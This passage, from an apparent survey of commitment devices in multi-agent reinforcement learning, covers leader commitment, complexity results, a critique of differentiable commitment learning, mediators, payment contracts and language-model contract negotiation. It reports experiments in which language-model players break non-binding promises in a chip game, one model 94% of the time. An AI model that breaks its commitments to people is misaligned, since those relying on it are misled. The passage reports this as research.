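Without signals, the leader can't achieve this. To make the follower continue past the first point, it has to offer at least 2 on average at the end, but then the follower will continue past the second point too. Suppose the leader instead chooses to offer 3 or 0 with equal probability and tells the follower the result at the second point. The follower continues and gets 3 if the result is 3, and stops and gets 1 if it is 0. It gets 2 on average, as much as by stopping at once, so it is willing to continue past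 the first point. The leader gets 2 half the time, or 1 on average. If the leader revealed the result before the first point, the follower would stop there whenever the result was 0, and the leader would always get 0.

The leader in this example has to remember its signal, because its last action must match that signal. It must also be bound by the lottery before it knows the result, which the rules of a Markov commitment game don't allow.

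To estimate how much leadership typically adds, Letchford and colleagues generated random games played over time. They compared the leader's payoff in three cases: when it could commit and send signals, in the correlated equilibrium that was best for it, and in a correlated equilibrium that divided the gains evenly between the players. Most of the leader's advantage over the even division came from choosing the best equilibrium, especially when the players were patient. Commitment added little beyond that, and its benefit fell as the number of actions grew.

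### How hard the plan is to find

Finding the leader's best plan over many periods is usually NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of famous problems that have no known ones. Letchford and colleagues proved NP-hardness for leaders with no memory, with limited memory, and with unlimited memory but no way to send signals.

Their proof for a leader without a memory uses a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A is true or B is false". The corresponding game has a state for each of A, B and so on. Chance picks one of the conditions, and the leader earns 1 only if its later action in one of these states fits that condition. The leader can't remember which condition was picked, so it has to act the same way every time it reaches the state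 for A. It can therefore earn 1 for certain only if the puzzle has a solution.

This argument no longer works if the leader has unlimited memory, because the leader could then treat A as true for one condition and false for another. The argument for that case instead uses the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Each item the leader includes in its plan gives the leader some value and reduces the follower's payoff, and the follower refuses to take part if the total reduction exceeds a limit.

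Whether a fast method exists depends on the leader's powers and the structure of the game. In a game tree, every point has one history, so the leader automatically remembers what has happened. In a Markov game, many histories can lead to the same state, so a game with few states can have an enormous tree. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of two players who take turns removing one or two matches from a pile. The number of states grows in proportion to the number of matches, but the tree grows exponentially.

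They found the first fast method for a leader with signals in games with chance events, shared states and a fixed end, as long as the players take turns. It works because the leader loses nothing by threatening the worst possible punishment for any disobedience, since a follower who obeys never triggers it. Aradhye and colleagues use the same idea in games without chance. Their leader keeps a small set of memory states that recommend actions to the follower. If the follower departs from a recommendation, the memory moves permanently to a "red flag" state, and the leader punishes the follower from then on.

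The table summarizes the results for two players. "Fast" means the running time is polynomial in the size of the game.

| Game | Leader's powers | Difficulty | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Probabilities | Fast | Conitzer |
| Tree, players take turns, no chance | Probabilities | Fast | Bošanský and colleagues |
| Tree, players take turns, chance | Probabilities | NP-hard | Bošanský and colleagues |
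| Tree, simultaneous moves, no chance | Probabilities | NP-hard | Bošanský and colleagues |
| Tree, with or without chance or simultaneous moves | Probabilities and signals | Fast | Bošanský and colleagues |
| Shared states, players take turns, no chance | Probabilities and memory | Fast | Aradhye and colleagues |
| Shared states, players take turns, chance | Probabilities and memory | NP-hard | Aradhye and colleagues |
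| Shared states, players take turns, chance, fixed end | Probabilities, memory and signals | Fast | Zhang and colleagues |
| Stochastic game, simultaneous moves | No memory or a limited one, with or without signals | NP-hard | Letchford and colleagues |
| Stochastic game, simultaneous moves | Unlimited memory, no signals | NP-hard | Letchford and colleagues |
| Stochastic game, simultaneous moves | Unlimited memory and signals | Approximate method | Letchford and colleagues |

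Signals raise the leader's payoff and also make the problem easier. They let the leader average between any two plans, which fills any gaps in the set of payoff pairs it can bring about. Without signals, the leader may have to search through separate pieces of that set.

Dibangoye and colleagues have a method for planning without signals. Because no one can tell how the follower will respond to an unfinished plan, the method tracks every situation that the follower's possible responses could have produced, and each player's payoffs so far. It works out which response the follower prefers only once the plan is complete. It discards a situation if another has the same probabilities for the current state and better payoffs. In their tests, the method ran faster than earlier ones and gave leaders higher payoffs, although finding the best plan that uses no randomness or memory remains NP-hard.

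With mutual consent, the difficulty depends on which threats are allowed. For two agents who meet once, solving one linear program per agent gives their minmax values, which identify every definite outcome that a Nash equilibrium can sustain. Subgame perfection requires a Nash equilibrium of the original game as the fallback, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding one (own calculation).

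## Learning what to propose and when to commit

Agents that know the payoffs and each other's policies can calculate which agreements to accept. Zhu and colleagues designed differentiable commitment learning for agents that start without this knowledge and have to find good agreements by trial and error. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Each agent has one neural network for each of its three policies and a fourth that estimates action values. "Differentiable" refers to the main idea, which is that an agent can calculate how a small change in its proposals would affect the other agents' willingness to consent.

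### One round of training

Training repeats the same four steps:

1. *Play.* The agents play a batch of games with their current policies and record every state, proposal, answer, action and reward.
2. *Add up rewards.* For each step of each game, each agent computes the discounted sum of its rewards from that step to the end.
3. *Fit the action values.* Each agent adjusts its estimate of Qᵢ(s, a) to bring it as close as possible to those sums, measured by the average squared error.
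4. *Update the policies.* Each agent changes its action, consent and proposal policies slightly, in the direction that should raise its expected payoff.

The agents then discard the old games and play new ones. In the main experiments, they did this 10,000 times.

One estimate of Q is enough, because Q is the same for agreed and freely chosen actions. Two agents that happen to cooperate without an agreement therefore learn what an agreement to cooperate would be worth. Estimating Q for joint actions also gives an agent a steadier target. If Row estimated only the value of its own cooperation, that value would change whenever Column changed its strategy. The value of a joint action is a fixed entry in the payoff table in a one-period game, but it still changes in longer games because Q includes later rewards, which depend on how everyone will play.

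### The three gradients

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a policy's parameters raises the agent's payoff fastest. To write the gradients compactly, let z be 1 if all agents consent and 0 otherwise, and let z₋ⱼ be 1 if all agents other than j consent. Let a be a joint action drawn from the action policies, and let

Wᵢ = z · Qᵢ(s, m) + (1 − z) · Qᵢ(s, a),

which is what agent i gets from the proposals and answers that have come up. Zhu and colleagues derive three gradients, each proportional to the average of one of these expressions over many periods of play:

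- *Action policy:* (1 − z) · Qᵢ(s, a) · ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)
- *Consent policy:* Wᵢ · ∇ log ψᵢ(cᵢ | s, m) + z₋ᵢ · [Qᵢ(s, m) − Qᵢ(s, a)] · ∇1(cᵢ = 1)
- *Proposal policy:* Wᵢ · [∇ log φᵢ(mᵢ | s) + Σⱼ ∇ log ψⱼ(cⱼ | s, m)] + Σⱼ z₋ⱼ · [Qᵢ(s, m) − Qᵢ(s, a)] · ∇1(cⱼ = 1)

∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters of the policy in question, cⱼ is agent j's answer, and 1(cⱼ = 1) is 1 if agent j consents and 0 if it refuses.

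Score functions such as ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) point in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Weighting them by the resulting payoff and averaging gives an update that makes choices that turned out well more frequent. In the action gradient, the factor 1 − z removes every period that ended in agreement, because the action policy had no effect there. Once agents agree 99% of the time, only 1% of their experience trains their fallback behaviour, even though that behaviour determines which agreements are worth accepting.

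The remaining terms distinguish the method from others. In the consent gradient, the extra term compares the agreement with no-agreement play whenever the agent's own answer is decisive. In the proposal gradient, the extra terms represent how a change in the agent's proposal would alter everyone's answers.

### Are the gradients unbiased?

Zhu and colleagues describe these gradients as unbiased, meaning that their average equals the true gradient. The formulas are correct, but only because the extra terms are zero. The average over discrete proposals and answers is a sum of each combination's value times its probability. The answers are fixed within a combination, so changing a policy can't change 1(cⱼ = 1). The proposals are fixed too, so changing agent i's proposal policy can't change the probability that agent j accepts that joint proposal. Policy changes affect only the probabilities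 of the combinations, so the exact gradients need only (1 − z) · Qᵢ(s, a) · ∇ log πᵢ, Wᵢ · ∇ log ψᵢ and Wᵢ · ∇ log φᵢ (own calculation).

The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example confirms this. Each agent proposes C with probability 0.8, consents to (C, C) with probability 0.9 and to no other proposal, and otherwise defects. If Row proposes C with probability p and consents to (C, C) with probability q, its payoff for one period is −2 + p × 0.8 × q × 0.9. Raising q increases the payoff at a rate of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576. The score function alone gives the same number. The joint proposal is (C, C) 64% of the time, and consenting then raises Row's average payoff by 0.9, from −2 to −1.1, so the rate is 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.576. For p, both methods give 0.648 (own calculation).

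In training, however, the extra terms are not zero. A yes or no can't change by a small amount, so Zhu and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax sampling. The computer adds random noise to the scores of "yes" and "no", then produces a blend such as 0.93 yes and 0.07 no instead of picking the higher one. The blend varies smoothly with the network's parameters, so the computer can differentiate through it. A setting called the temperature controls how far the blend is from a definite answer. Zhu and colleagues treat proposals the same way.

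For the consent policy, the relaxed term mostly duplicates what the score function already measures. At full strength, it would add another 0.576 in the example, doubling the gradient without changing its direction. Its actual strength depends on the temperature. When an agent is equally likely to consent or refuse, the term adds about a tenth of the true gradient at a temperature of 10 and two thirds at a temperature of 1 (own calculation). In the Prisoner's Dilemma runs, the temperature started at 10 and fell to 1.

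The proposal policy is different, because the relaxed terms count a proposal's effect on acceptance a second time but leave out its effect on the agreement's value. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make either of two offers. The greedy offer is worth 4 more to it than no agreement, and the others accept it half the time, for an average gain of 2. The generous offer is worth 2 more than no agreement, and the others accept it 80% of the time, for an average gain of 1.6. The true gradient therefore favours the greedy offer by 0.4. A relaxed term at full strength multiplies the difference in acceptance, 0.3, by the average value of an agreement, 3, and so favours the generous offer by 0.9. This outweighs the true gradient, so the agent would learn to make the generous offer even though the greedy one gains it more on average (own calculation, for acceptance that varies evenly between the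 two offers).

So the relaxed terms push agents towards proposals that others accept, as long as the agreement benefits the proposer. This push is a bias, though it may well help them find agreements, and gradients of this kind are often less noisy than score functions. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-wrote Zhu and colleagues' paper, call Gumbel-Softmax a biased estimator in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. Zhu and colleagues report no runs with the score functions alone, so their results don't show how much the relaxed terms contribute.

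Other approximations add to the bias. The agents use learned estimates of Q instead of the true values. In the longer games, they made 30 updates in each round of training, and if those updates reused one batch, all but the first used games played with slightly outdated policies. In the 16-step grid game described below, the state contains the agents' positions but not the number of steps left, so a single estimate of Q has to cover both the start of the game, when many rewards are still to come, and the end, when few are.

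### Learning about the other agents

An agent needs the other agents' consent policies to calculate how its proposal affects their answers. In the centralised version of the method, it has direct access to these policies during training, although agents can keep them private in play.

In the decentralised version, each agent keeps its own model of every other agent's policies and action values and differentiates through those models instead. To model another agent's action values, it still has to observe that agent's rewards. It models the other agent's policies by running its own learning method on those rewards, rather than by imitating the behaviour it sees, and assumes that the other agent is learning in the same way. If the other agent learned by a different method, the model could be wrong even after long observation.

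The number of networks also grows quickly. With four networks per agent, ten agents need 40 networks in the centralised version and 400 in the decentralised one (own calculation).

### A penalty for harmful proposals

To steer agents away from mutual defection, Zhu and colleagues add what they call incentive-compatible constraints to the training of the proposal policy. The term has a different meaning here than in games with private information. Joint proposals must on average give every agent at least as much as no-agreement play:

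average of Qᵢ(s, m) over proposals ≥ Uᵢ(s), for every agent i.

When proposals violate this condition, each agent adjusts its proposal policy to reduce the penalty

λ · Σⱼ min{0, average of Qⱼ(s, m) − Uⱼ(s)},

which is negative and sums the shortfalls of all the agents, including the others. In slides for a talk, Zhu and colleagues give the weight λ as 1 for the version with the penalty and 0 for the version without it.

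The training algorithm is stricter than this formula because it applies the minimum to each sampled proposal instead of to the average. If proposals are equally likely to leave an agent one unit better or worse off than no agreement, the formula gives no penalty, but the algorithm gives an average penalty of half a unit (own calculation).

Zhu and colleagues argue that the constraints don't require agents to sacrifice self-interest, since an agent can still refuse any proposal that doesn't benefit it. The penalty affects only what agents propose, and they learn their consent and action policies from their own payoffs alone. A sensible partner would also refuse a proposal that would harm it, so an agent usually loses nothing by not making one.

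Besides discouraging hopeless offers, the penalty can stop an agent from exploiting its partner's mistakes. Suppose Column always proposes C, accepts (C, C), and with probability q mistakenly agrees to cooperate while Row defects. Without an agreement, both defect. A self-interested Row expects −1 from proposing C and −2 + 2q from proposing D, so it proposes D when q is above ½. With the penalty, Row also counts the unit that Column would lose, which lowers the value of proposing D to −3 + 2q. Row then proposes C whenever q is below 1 (own calculation).

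The penalty can also override self-interest at the start of training. Suppose two agents make every choice with even odds. Each gets −1.5 on average when they play without an agreement, and they accept any joint proposal with probability ¼. Row then averages −1.625 by proposing C and −1.375 by proposing D, and this difference of 0.25 pushes it towards D. Proposing C gives Row a higher payoff only once Column has learned to refuse exploitative proposals and both have learned to defect without an agreement. But the penalty, as the algorithm applies it, is on average 0.5 smaller when Row proposes C, which is enough to reverse the push (own calculation, with exact gradients).

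These agents therefore consider only their own interests when deciding whether to accept a proposal, but partly consider others' interests when making one. Whether that matters depends on how much the penalty affected the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents learned to cooperate without the penalty, though more slowly, so self-interest was enough. Whether it is enough in larger groups remains unknown, because all the public goods runs used the penalty.

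### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the grid

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with three others. In independent PPO, each agent learns alone with proximal policy optimization, a standard method that limits how much a policy changes in one update. In mediated learning, a third party tries to maximize the agents' total payoff, with or without constraints meant to give agents no reason to deviate. In MOCA, agents learn contracts that transfer rewards between them. The researchers averaged each result over ten runs with different random seeds.

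In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained by the new method learned to propose C, to consent to (C, C) and to defect if there was no agreement. These are the policies in Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium proof. The decentralised agents learned them too, but with larger swings along the way because their models of each other were poor at first. Zhu and colleagues plot the probability of proposing C on a scale that starts at 0.3, below the 0.5 one would expect of an untrained agent. That would fit an early push towards D like the one calculated above.

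The grid game has 16 steps and a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. Agent 1 starts in cell 0 and agent 2 in cell 3. At each step, each agent moves one cell up or down, or stays where it is if it has reached the end of the row. With positions p₁ and p₂, the rewards are

r₁ = p₁ − 2(3 − p₂) and r₂ = (3 − p₂) − 2p₁.

At each step, an agent gains 1 for every cell it has advanced from its starting point, and the other agent loses 2 for each of those cells. If neither advances, both get 0. If both advance as far as they can, each gets about −42 at the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhu and colleagues used. If only one advances, it gets about 42 and the other −83 (own calculation). Agreements that last one step are enough here, because both agents benefit immediately when they stay at their starting points.

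| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Grid game |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable commitment learning | Mutual cooperation, total payoff −2 | Cooperation, with a total of 0 |
| Mediator without constraints | Second best | No stable cooperation |
| Mediator with constraints | Neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection | No stable cooperation |
| Independent PPO | Mutual defection, total payoff −4 | No stable cooperation |
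| MOCA | Mutual defection, total payoff −4 | No stable cooperation |

Zhu and colleagues add that their agents are robust against malicious partners, such as one that always proposes defection. They infer this from the learned policies and report no games against such a partner. The inference is sound for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where these policies guarantee an agent at least −2. But agents trained by independent PPO have the same guarantee because they always defect. A harder test would use a partner that is malicious during training, while the agent is still learning its consent policy, or a game in which harmful proposals are hard to recognize.

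### Separating the device from the algorithm

These are very small problems. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four joint actions and one state, so an agent has only four action values to learn. The grid has 16 combinations of positions and four joint actions, which makes 64 values, or 1,024 if the step is included (own calculation). A person could solve either game with a table. The experiments show that agents can learn to use proposals and consent, but they don't show that the method would work in games too large to solve in other ways.

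A more serious problem is that the comparison changes two things at once, because Zhu and colleagues' agents have a new learning algorithm and can also make binding agreements. By Zhu and colleagues' description, none of the other methods lets agents propose actions and bind themselves by mutual consent. Independent PPO agents play the original Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so even a perfect learning algorithm would end up defecting. Their failure is evidence for the commitment device but doesn't show how well they learn.

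The fair comparison would be to have PPO agents play the Markov commitment game. This would be easy, since the game can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov game with three substeps, which PPO agents can play without any change to their algorithm. If they also learned to cooperate, the commitment device would explain most of the cooperation, but if they got stuck in mutual defection, that would support the new algorithm.

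MOCA agents can also commit themselves, but through contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5 would make cooperation the better choice for both, whatever the other did (own calculation). So MOCA's failure has to do with finding and accepting such a contract. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the lack of a suitable set of possible contracts and hand-crafted rules, which suggests that a different set-up might have done better.

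The methods also differed in how much they explored. The listed settings for the new method and for mediated learning, but not those for PPO and MOCA, include a bonus for random behaviour that started large and then shrank. Such a bonus could matter because it can keep agents proposing C until their partners have learned when to consent.

In an earlier experiment, *Learning to Commit in Repeated Games* (Airiau and Sen, 2006) separated the two factors by running the same learning algorithm with and without the ability to commit. In each round, a player could offer to commit to an action. If both offered, a coin toss decided which one could commit, and the other then saw the committed action and chose its best reply. This is a form of Stackelberg commitment in which the players learn whether to lead. The players didn't need to see each other's payoffs, unlike Zhu and colleagues' decentralised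 agents.

Airiau and Sen tested this on all 57 structurally different games with two players, two actions each, a strict ranking of the four outcomes and no outcome that both players like best. One of them was this game:

| | Column plays 0 | Column plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 0** | 2, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **Row plays 1** | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |

Row prefers 0 whatever Column does, so without commitment both play 0. If Row commits to 1, Column also plays 1, and both gain. Commitment gave both players higher payoffs in five of the 57 games, and only two games with commitment ended in an inefficient result. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the follower defects.

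They also generated 1,000 random games each with three, five and seven actions per player. To measure how much room for improvement was left, they took the payoffs that equilibria of the repeated game could achieve and calculated the share that would have been better for both players than the actual result. With commitment the share was at most 10%, and without it about three times as high. Because the algorithm was the same, the difference comes from the device. (They did, however, build the follower's best reply into the game instead of letting the players learn it.)

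The coin toss also resolved conflicts between proposals. Suppose two people want to go out together but prefer different places, and each offers to commit to their own favourite. The coin decides where they go, so they always meet, and each gets their favourite half the time on average. In a Markov commitment game, incompatible proposals lead to no agreement.

### Later work

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) also varied the commitment device. Four identical agents, representing countries, could propose and accept agreements in pairs to reduce emissions. Nonbinding agreements changed neither actions nor payoffs, and an agent still gained by reducing its own effort at the others' expense. Binding agreements carried a penalty for doing less than promised. When the penalty was high, the agents avoided ambitious commitments, and their collective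 reward fell. Agents in a Markov commitment game can't break an agreement, so they wouldn't face this penalty, but the result shows that learning agents may respond to stronger enforcement by promising less.

Lin and colleagues make the opposite comparison, testing several algorithms in the same game. At each step, a donor sees a recipient's reputation and decides how much to give, and the recipient then sends a signal that becomes part of the donor's reputation. One algorithm, like differentiable commitment learning, differentiates through models of the other agents, but it fits these models to public observations of their behaviour. It achieved 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, the same as with direct access to the others' policies. Four other methods learned to respond to all partners in the same way whenever the game required agents to distinguish between them.

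This supports the idea that an agent benefits from calculating its influence on others. However, Lin and colleagues tested one learner among agents with fixed rules, whereas all agents learn at once in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Lin and colleagues' game also has no binding agreements, and its actions and signals are continuous, so it doesn't need Gumbel-Softmax.

Another paper by some of the same researchers, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, does not use gradients. Instead, a language model reads the source code of another agent's policy, then writes and refines a program that responds to it. The paper tests this method on coordination games and a foraging task in a grid.

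Zhu's *Publications* list for 2025 and 2026 includes these papers and one on gossip among language-model agents, but no direct sequel on Markov commitment games. There also seems to be no independent replication of the experiments, so the evidence that agents can learn to use proposals and consent still comes from the original paper.

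## Mediators, payments and written contracts

A Markov commitment game binds each agent to its own action, and only if everyone agrees. Researchers have also studied agents that hand their decisions to a third party, and agents that stay free to act but owe each other payments for what they do. These arrangements differ in what agents promise, who has to consent, whether rewards change and who enforces the result:

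| Arrangement | What an agent promises | Who must consent | Do rewards change? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov commitment game | Its own next action, or a list of actions | Every agent | No | The environment |
| Markov mediator | To let the mediator act for it | Each agent, for itself only | No | The mediator, by acting in the agent's place |
| Payment contract | To pay set amounts, depending on what happens | Every agent | Yes, but their total doesn't | Whoever can observe events and transfer rewards |

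A game from Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much the differences can matter. It is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Column can also sacrifice its own payoff for Row's benefit:

| | Column defects | Column cooperates | Column sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |

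Without commitment, both players defect and get 1 each. With proposals and consent, they can agree to cooperate, for a total of 4. Column won't agree to sacrifice because it gets more by refusing. A mediator can toss a coin between mutual cooperation and sacrifice, which gives Row 3.5 and Column 1 on average, a total of 4.5. With payments, Column can sacrifice and receive 2 from Row, which leaves Row with 3 and Column with 2, the highest possible total of 5 (own calculation).

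### Handing over the choice of action

The idea of a mediator comes from Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. In the version by Ivanov and colleagues, each agent either chooses its own action or lets the mediator choose for it. The agents that hand over control form a coalition, and the mediator can follow a different policy for each possible coalition. An agent gives up control before it knows which action the mediator will choose, so it has to know or learn how the mediator behaves. In a Markov commitment game, by contrast, an agent sees the joint proposal before it consents.

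In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both hand over control, and defect for a player who hands it over alone. In the experiments, both agents handed over control about 96% of the time, whereas without a mediator they almost always defected.

With more than two agents, some may prefer to stay outside the mediator's coalition and free ride. In a three-agent public goods game, for example, each contributed unit becomes two, which all three agents share equally. If the mediator contributes for any coalition of two or more, two members gain 1/3 each and the outsider gains 4/3. The outsider would gain only 1 by joining, so it stays out.

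To prevent this, Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator to maximize its members' total reward under two constraints:

- *Incentive compatibility:* an agent in the coalition should expect at least as much as it would get by leaving.
- *Encouragement:* an agent outside the coalition should expect no more than it would get by joining.

Both constraints apply on average over the coalitions that might form. If members would do better outside the coalition, the mediator puts more weight on a member's own reward when it chooses that member's action. If outsiders are doing too well, it puts a negative weight on their rewards. These weights keep growing until the constraints hold.

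In the game with three agents, the mediator should contribute with probability 3/4 when only two have joined. The outsider then expects 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.774 for two members and 0.996 for three. The agents' average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
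|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

The mediator can discourage the free riding that sincere consent allows, but this reduces its members' gains. In the earlier public goods game with ten agents and a factor of 1.5, suppose nine agents have joined. The mediator would have to contribute for them with a probability of at most 0.37 so that the tenth agent would not gain by staying out. Each member's gain would then fall from 0.35 to 0.13 (own calculation). An agent that refuses to join also can't block the arrangement for the others.

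The mediator knows which agent has stayed out of the coalition, so it can respond to that specific agent. In the earlier game, two agents may grab and a third can hit only one of them, so no single fallback deterred both. A mediator can have the third agent hit whichever of the two has stayed out, which makes the peaceful outcome an equilibrium (own calculation).

In return, the agents have to trust the mediator with direct control over their actions. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the mediator acts to benefit its members, and they train it with access to every agent's observations and rewards. An arrangement that is worthwhile on average can also turn out badly for a member on a particular occasion. In the game with the sacrifice option, Column gets nothing half the time and cannot withdraw after the coin toss.

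### How long the mediator keeps control

Agents can hand over control to a mediator for one period or for several. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in a two-period Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays −1 to the first agent and 4 to the second in the first period, and 2 to each in the second. Mutual defection always pays 0. The first agent handed over control in the first period 1% of the time when agents could decide again each period, and 99% when a single decision covered both periods.

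The longer commitment raises the total payoff from 4 to 7. The second agent's payoff rises from 2 to 6 (own calculation), but the first agent's falls from 2 to 1. If the first agent decides on each period separately, it can defect in the opening period and cooperate in the next. A single decision requires it to accept both periods or neither, and accepting both gives it 1 rather than 0. A longer commitment can thus increase the total partly by removing an option that one agent would have preferred.

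In another experiment, all the agents gained. Three agents played a ten-turn public goods game in which each could contribute half of its wealth every turn and the returns compounded. If the other two contribute, an agent that starts with one unit has 1.67 after a single turn if it stays out and 1.5 if it joins. After ten turns, it has 15.7 if it always stays out and 57.7 if it always joins (own calculation). The constrained mediator reached a normalized reward of 0.478 with one-turn commitments and 0.986 with ten-turn commitments. With ten-turn commitments, even the unconstrained mediator reached 0.963.

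### Paying for cooperation

A mediator cannot help when one agent bears all the costs and another gets all the benefits. Suppose cleaning a river costs an upstream village 1 and benefits a downstream village by 3. The downstream village has no favour to offer in return, so the upstream village will refuse any agreement about actions alone, however long it lasts. If the downstream village pays 2 for the cleaning, each village gains 1 (own calculation).

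*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen et al., 2024) studies agents who can agree to such binding payments in a Markov game. The agents still choose their own actions, but the contract changes the rewards for those actions. Haupt and colleagues proved that if all agents observe the full state and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes total reward. By contrast, when the Prisoner's Dilemma is played as a Markov commitment game, mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

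With two agents, one can see why. Suppose Row offers a contract, Column can only accept or refuse it, and play after a refusal doesn't depend on what Row offered. Row can then do the following:

1. Find the plan with the highest total reward, W.
2. Set a fine for departing from the plan, payable to the other agent and large enough that neither wants to depart.
3. Add a fixed payment that leaves Column with barely more than u, its payoff without a contract.

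Column accepts, and Row keeps almost W − u. Row can't get more than W − u from any contract, because Column wouldn't accept less than u and no plan has a total above W. So if an equilibrium had a total below W, Row could gain by offering this contract instead (own calculation).

By the same argument, the result can be very unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the prison payoffs, Row gets almost 0 and Column gets little more than −2, whereas proposals and consent can give them −1 each (own calculation). Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) note in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that learning agents have also ended up with contracts that give one of them nearly all the gain.

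The guarantee that the bad equilibrium disappears depends partly on payments and partly on one agent being able to make the other a complete offer. If Row could propose a plan for both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column would accept mutual cooperation even without payments. If both players had to write the same contract independently, they could get stuck with contracts that don't match, and both would defect (own calculation).

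Payment contracts also need rewards that agents can transfer, such as money, and terms for every situation that matters. Searching through all possible terms is difficult. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the learning algorithm of Christoffersen and colleagues fixed the conditions for payment in advance and learned only the amounts. Haupt and colleagues found that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare, even if agents see only part of the state, but they also give agents more to explore. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated search for contracts that are both feasible and profitable.

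Contracts can also work when nobody can observe an agent's actions, because payments can depend on results instead. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a principal that learns which payments to offer an agent over many steps, while the agent learns how to respond. Only the principal sets the terms, as in a Stackelberg game. The paper's algorithm provably reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

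### Contracts that language models negotiate

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had language models negotiate contracts with each other. Two copies of the same model, called Red and Blue, cross a board of 4 × 4 coloured squares and use up a chip of the square's colour for each move. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if it reaches the far corner, and nothing otherwise. Each is told to maximize its own score.

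Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards. On 20 boards, both players can finish alone, and on another 20, neither can finish without the other's chips. The remaining 40 are asymmetric boards, where Red can finish alone but Blue cannot.

In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. These promises aren't binding. When the time comes, the promiser may refuse to pay or may have run out of the right chips, and both count as defection. The researchers compared play with promises alone to play with one of three contracts, which the players negotiated before the first move:

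- *Coded squares contract:* the players list the squares they will pay for, and a program transfers the chips when the other player moves there.
- *Natural-language squares contract:* the players negotiate the same kind of deal, but another language model reads the conversation and judges which moves it covers.
- *Coded points contract:* the players agree to transfer up to 20 points when one of them finishes.

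These are the averages over the six models:

| | Share of highest joint reward | Both players finish | Promises broken | Both gain on asymmetric boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises alone | 77% | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| With coded squares contract | 89% | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| With natural-language squares contract | 75% | 57% | 33% | 9% |
| With coded points contract | 78% | 62% | 30% | 10% |

The coded squares contract helped most, although players broke their remaining promises almost as often as before. They made 38% fewer promises because the contract already covered some of the squares they needed. The contract's effect varied widely between models. Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its promises without a contract, and its joint reward rose from 52% to 82% of the maximum with one. LLaMA Scout broke 53% of its promises without a contract but gained nothing from having one.

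A second version of the game gives better evidence that binding matters. In this version, players swap chips immediately, so they don't have to rely on later help. The coded squares contract raised the joint reward by only 3 percentage points, from 81% to 84%, compared with 12 points when players had to rely on promises (own calculation).

However, players with a contract also had up to eight turns of negotiation before the game, which may have helped them plan. Letting players negotiate the same list of squares without making it binding could separate the effect of negotiation from that of enforcement. The two were not enough by themselves, because the natural-language contract had both and did slightly worse than promises alone.

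The problem was that the contracts were incomplete and the players relied on them too much. The model that judged the moves was not the cause, since it made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of squares contract covered a total of about 2.6 of the four squares needed per game. Players proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game under the coded contract but only 1.4 under the natural-language contract. Both players finished in 79% of games with the coded contract, 61% with promises alone and 46% with the natural-language contract.

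On asymmetric boards, the coded squares contract raised Blue's average score by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. Red can score 70 alone, so it gains only if it receives more help than it gives. For example, if Red pays for one of Blue's moves and Blue pays for two of Red's, Red scores 75 and Blue scores 65, instead of 70 and 0 (own calculation). The players rarely found such deals. In 49% of cases on these boards, both players agreed to pay for the same number of squares.

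Points contracts were less equal. On asymmetric boards, 39% of them gave points to only one player. On the other boards, Red, who always opened the negotiation, got about 60% of the points. This advantage was much smaller than in the theory of payment contracts, perhaps because Blue could make counter-offers.

The squares contract is a multi-step, conditional commitment because a player must pay for a particular future move if the other player makes it. The experiment tests whether agents benefit from binding themselves to future help. It doesn't test the repeated proposals of a Markov commitment game, because the players sign a contract only once and can't revise it as the board changes. Each model also played only against itself, usually once per board. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may negotiate better.

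### Who enforces an agreement

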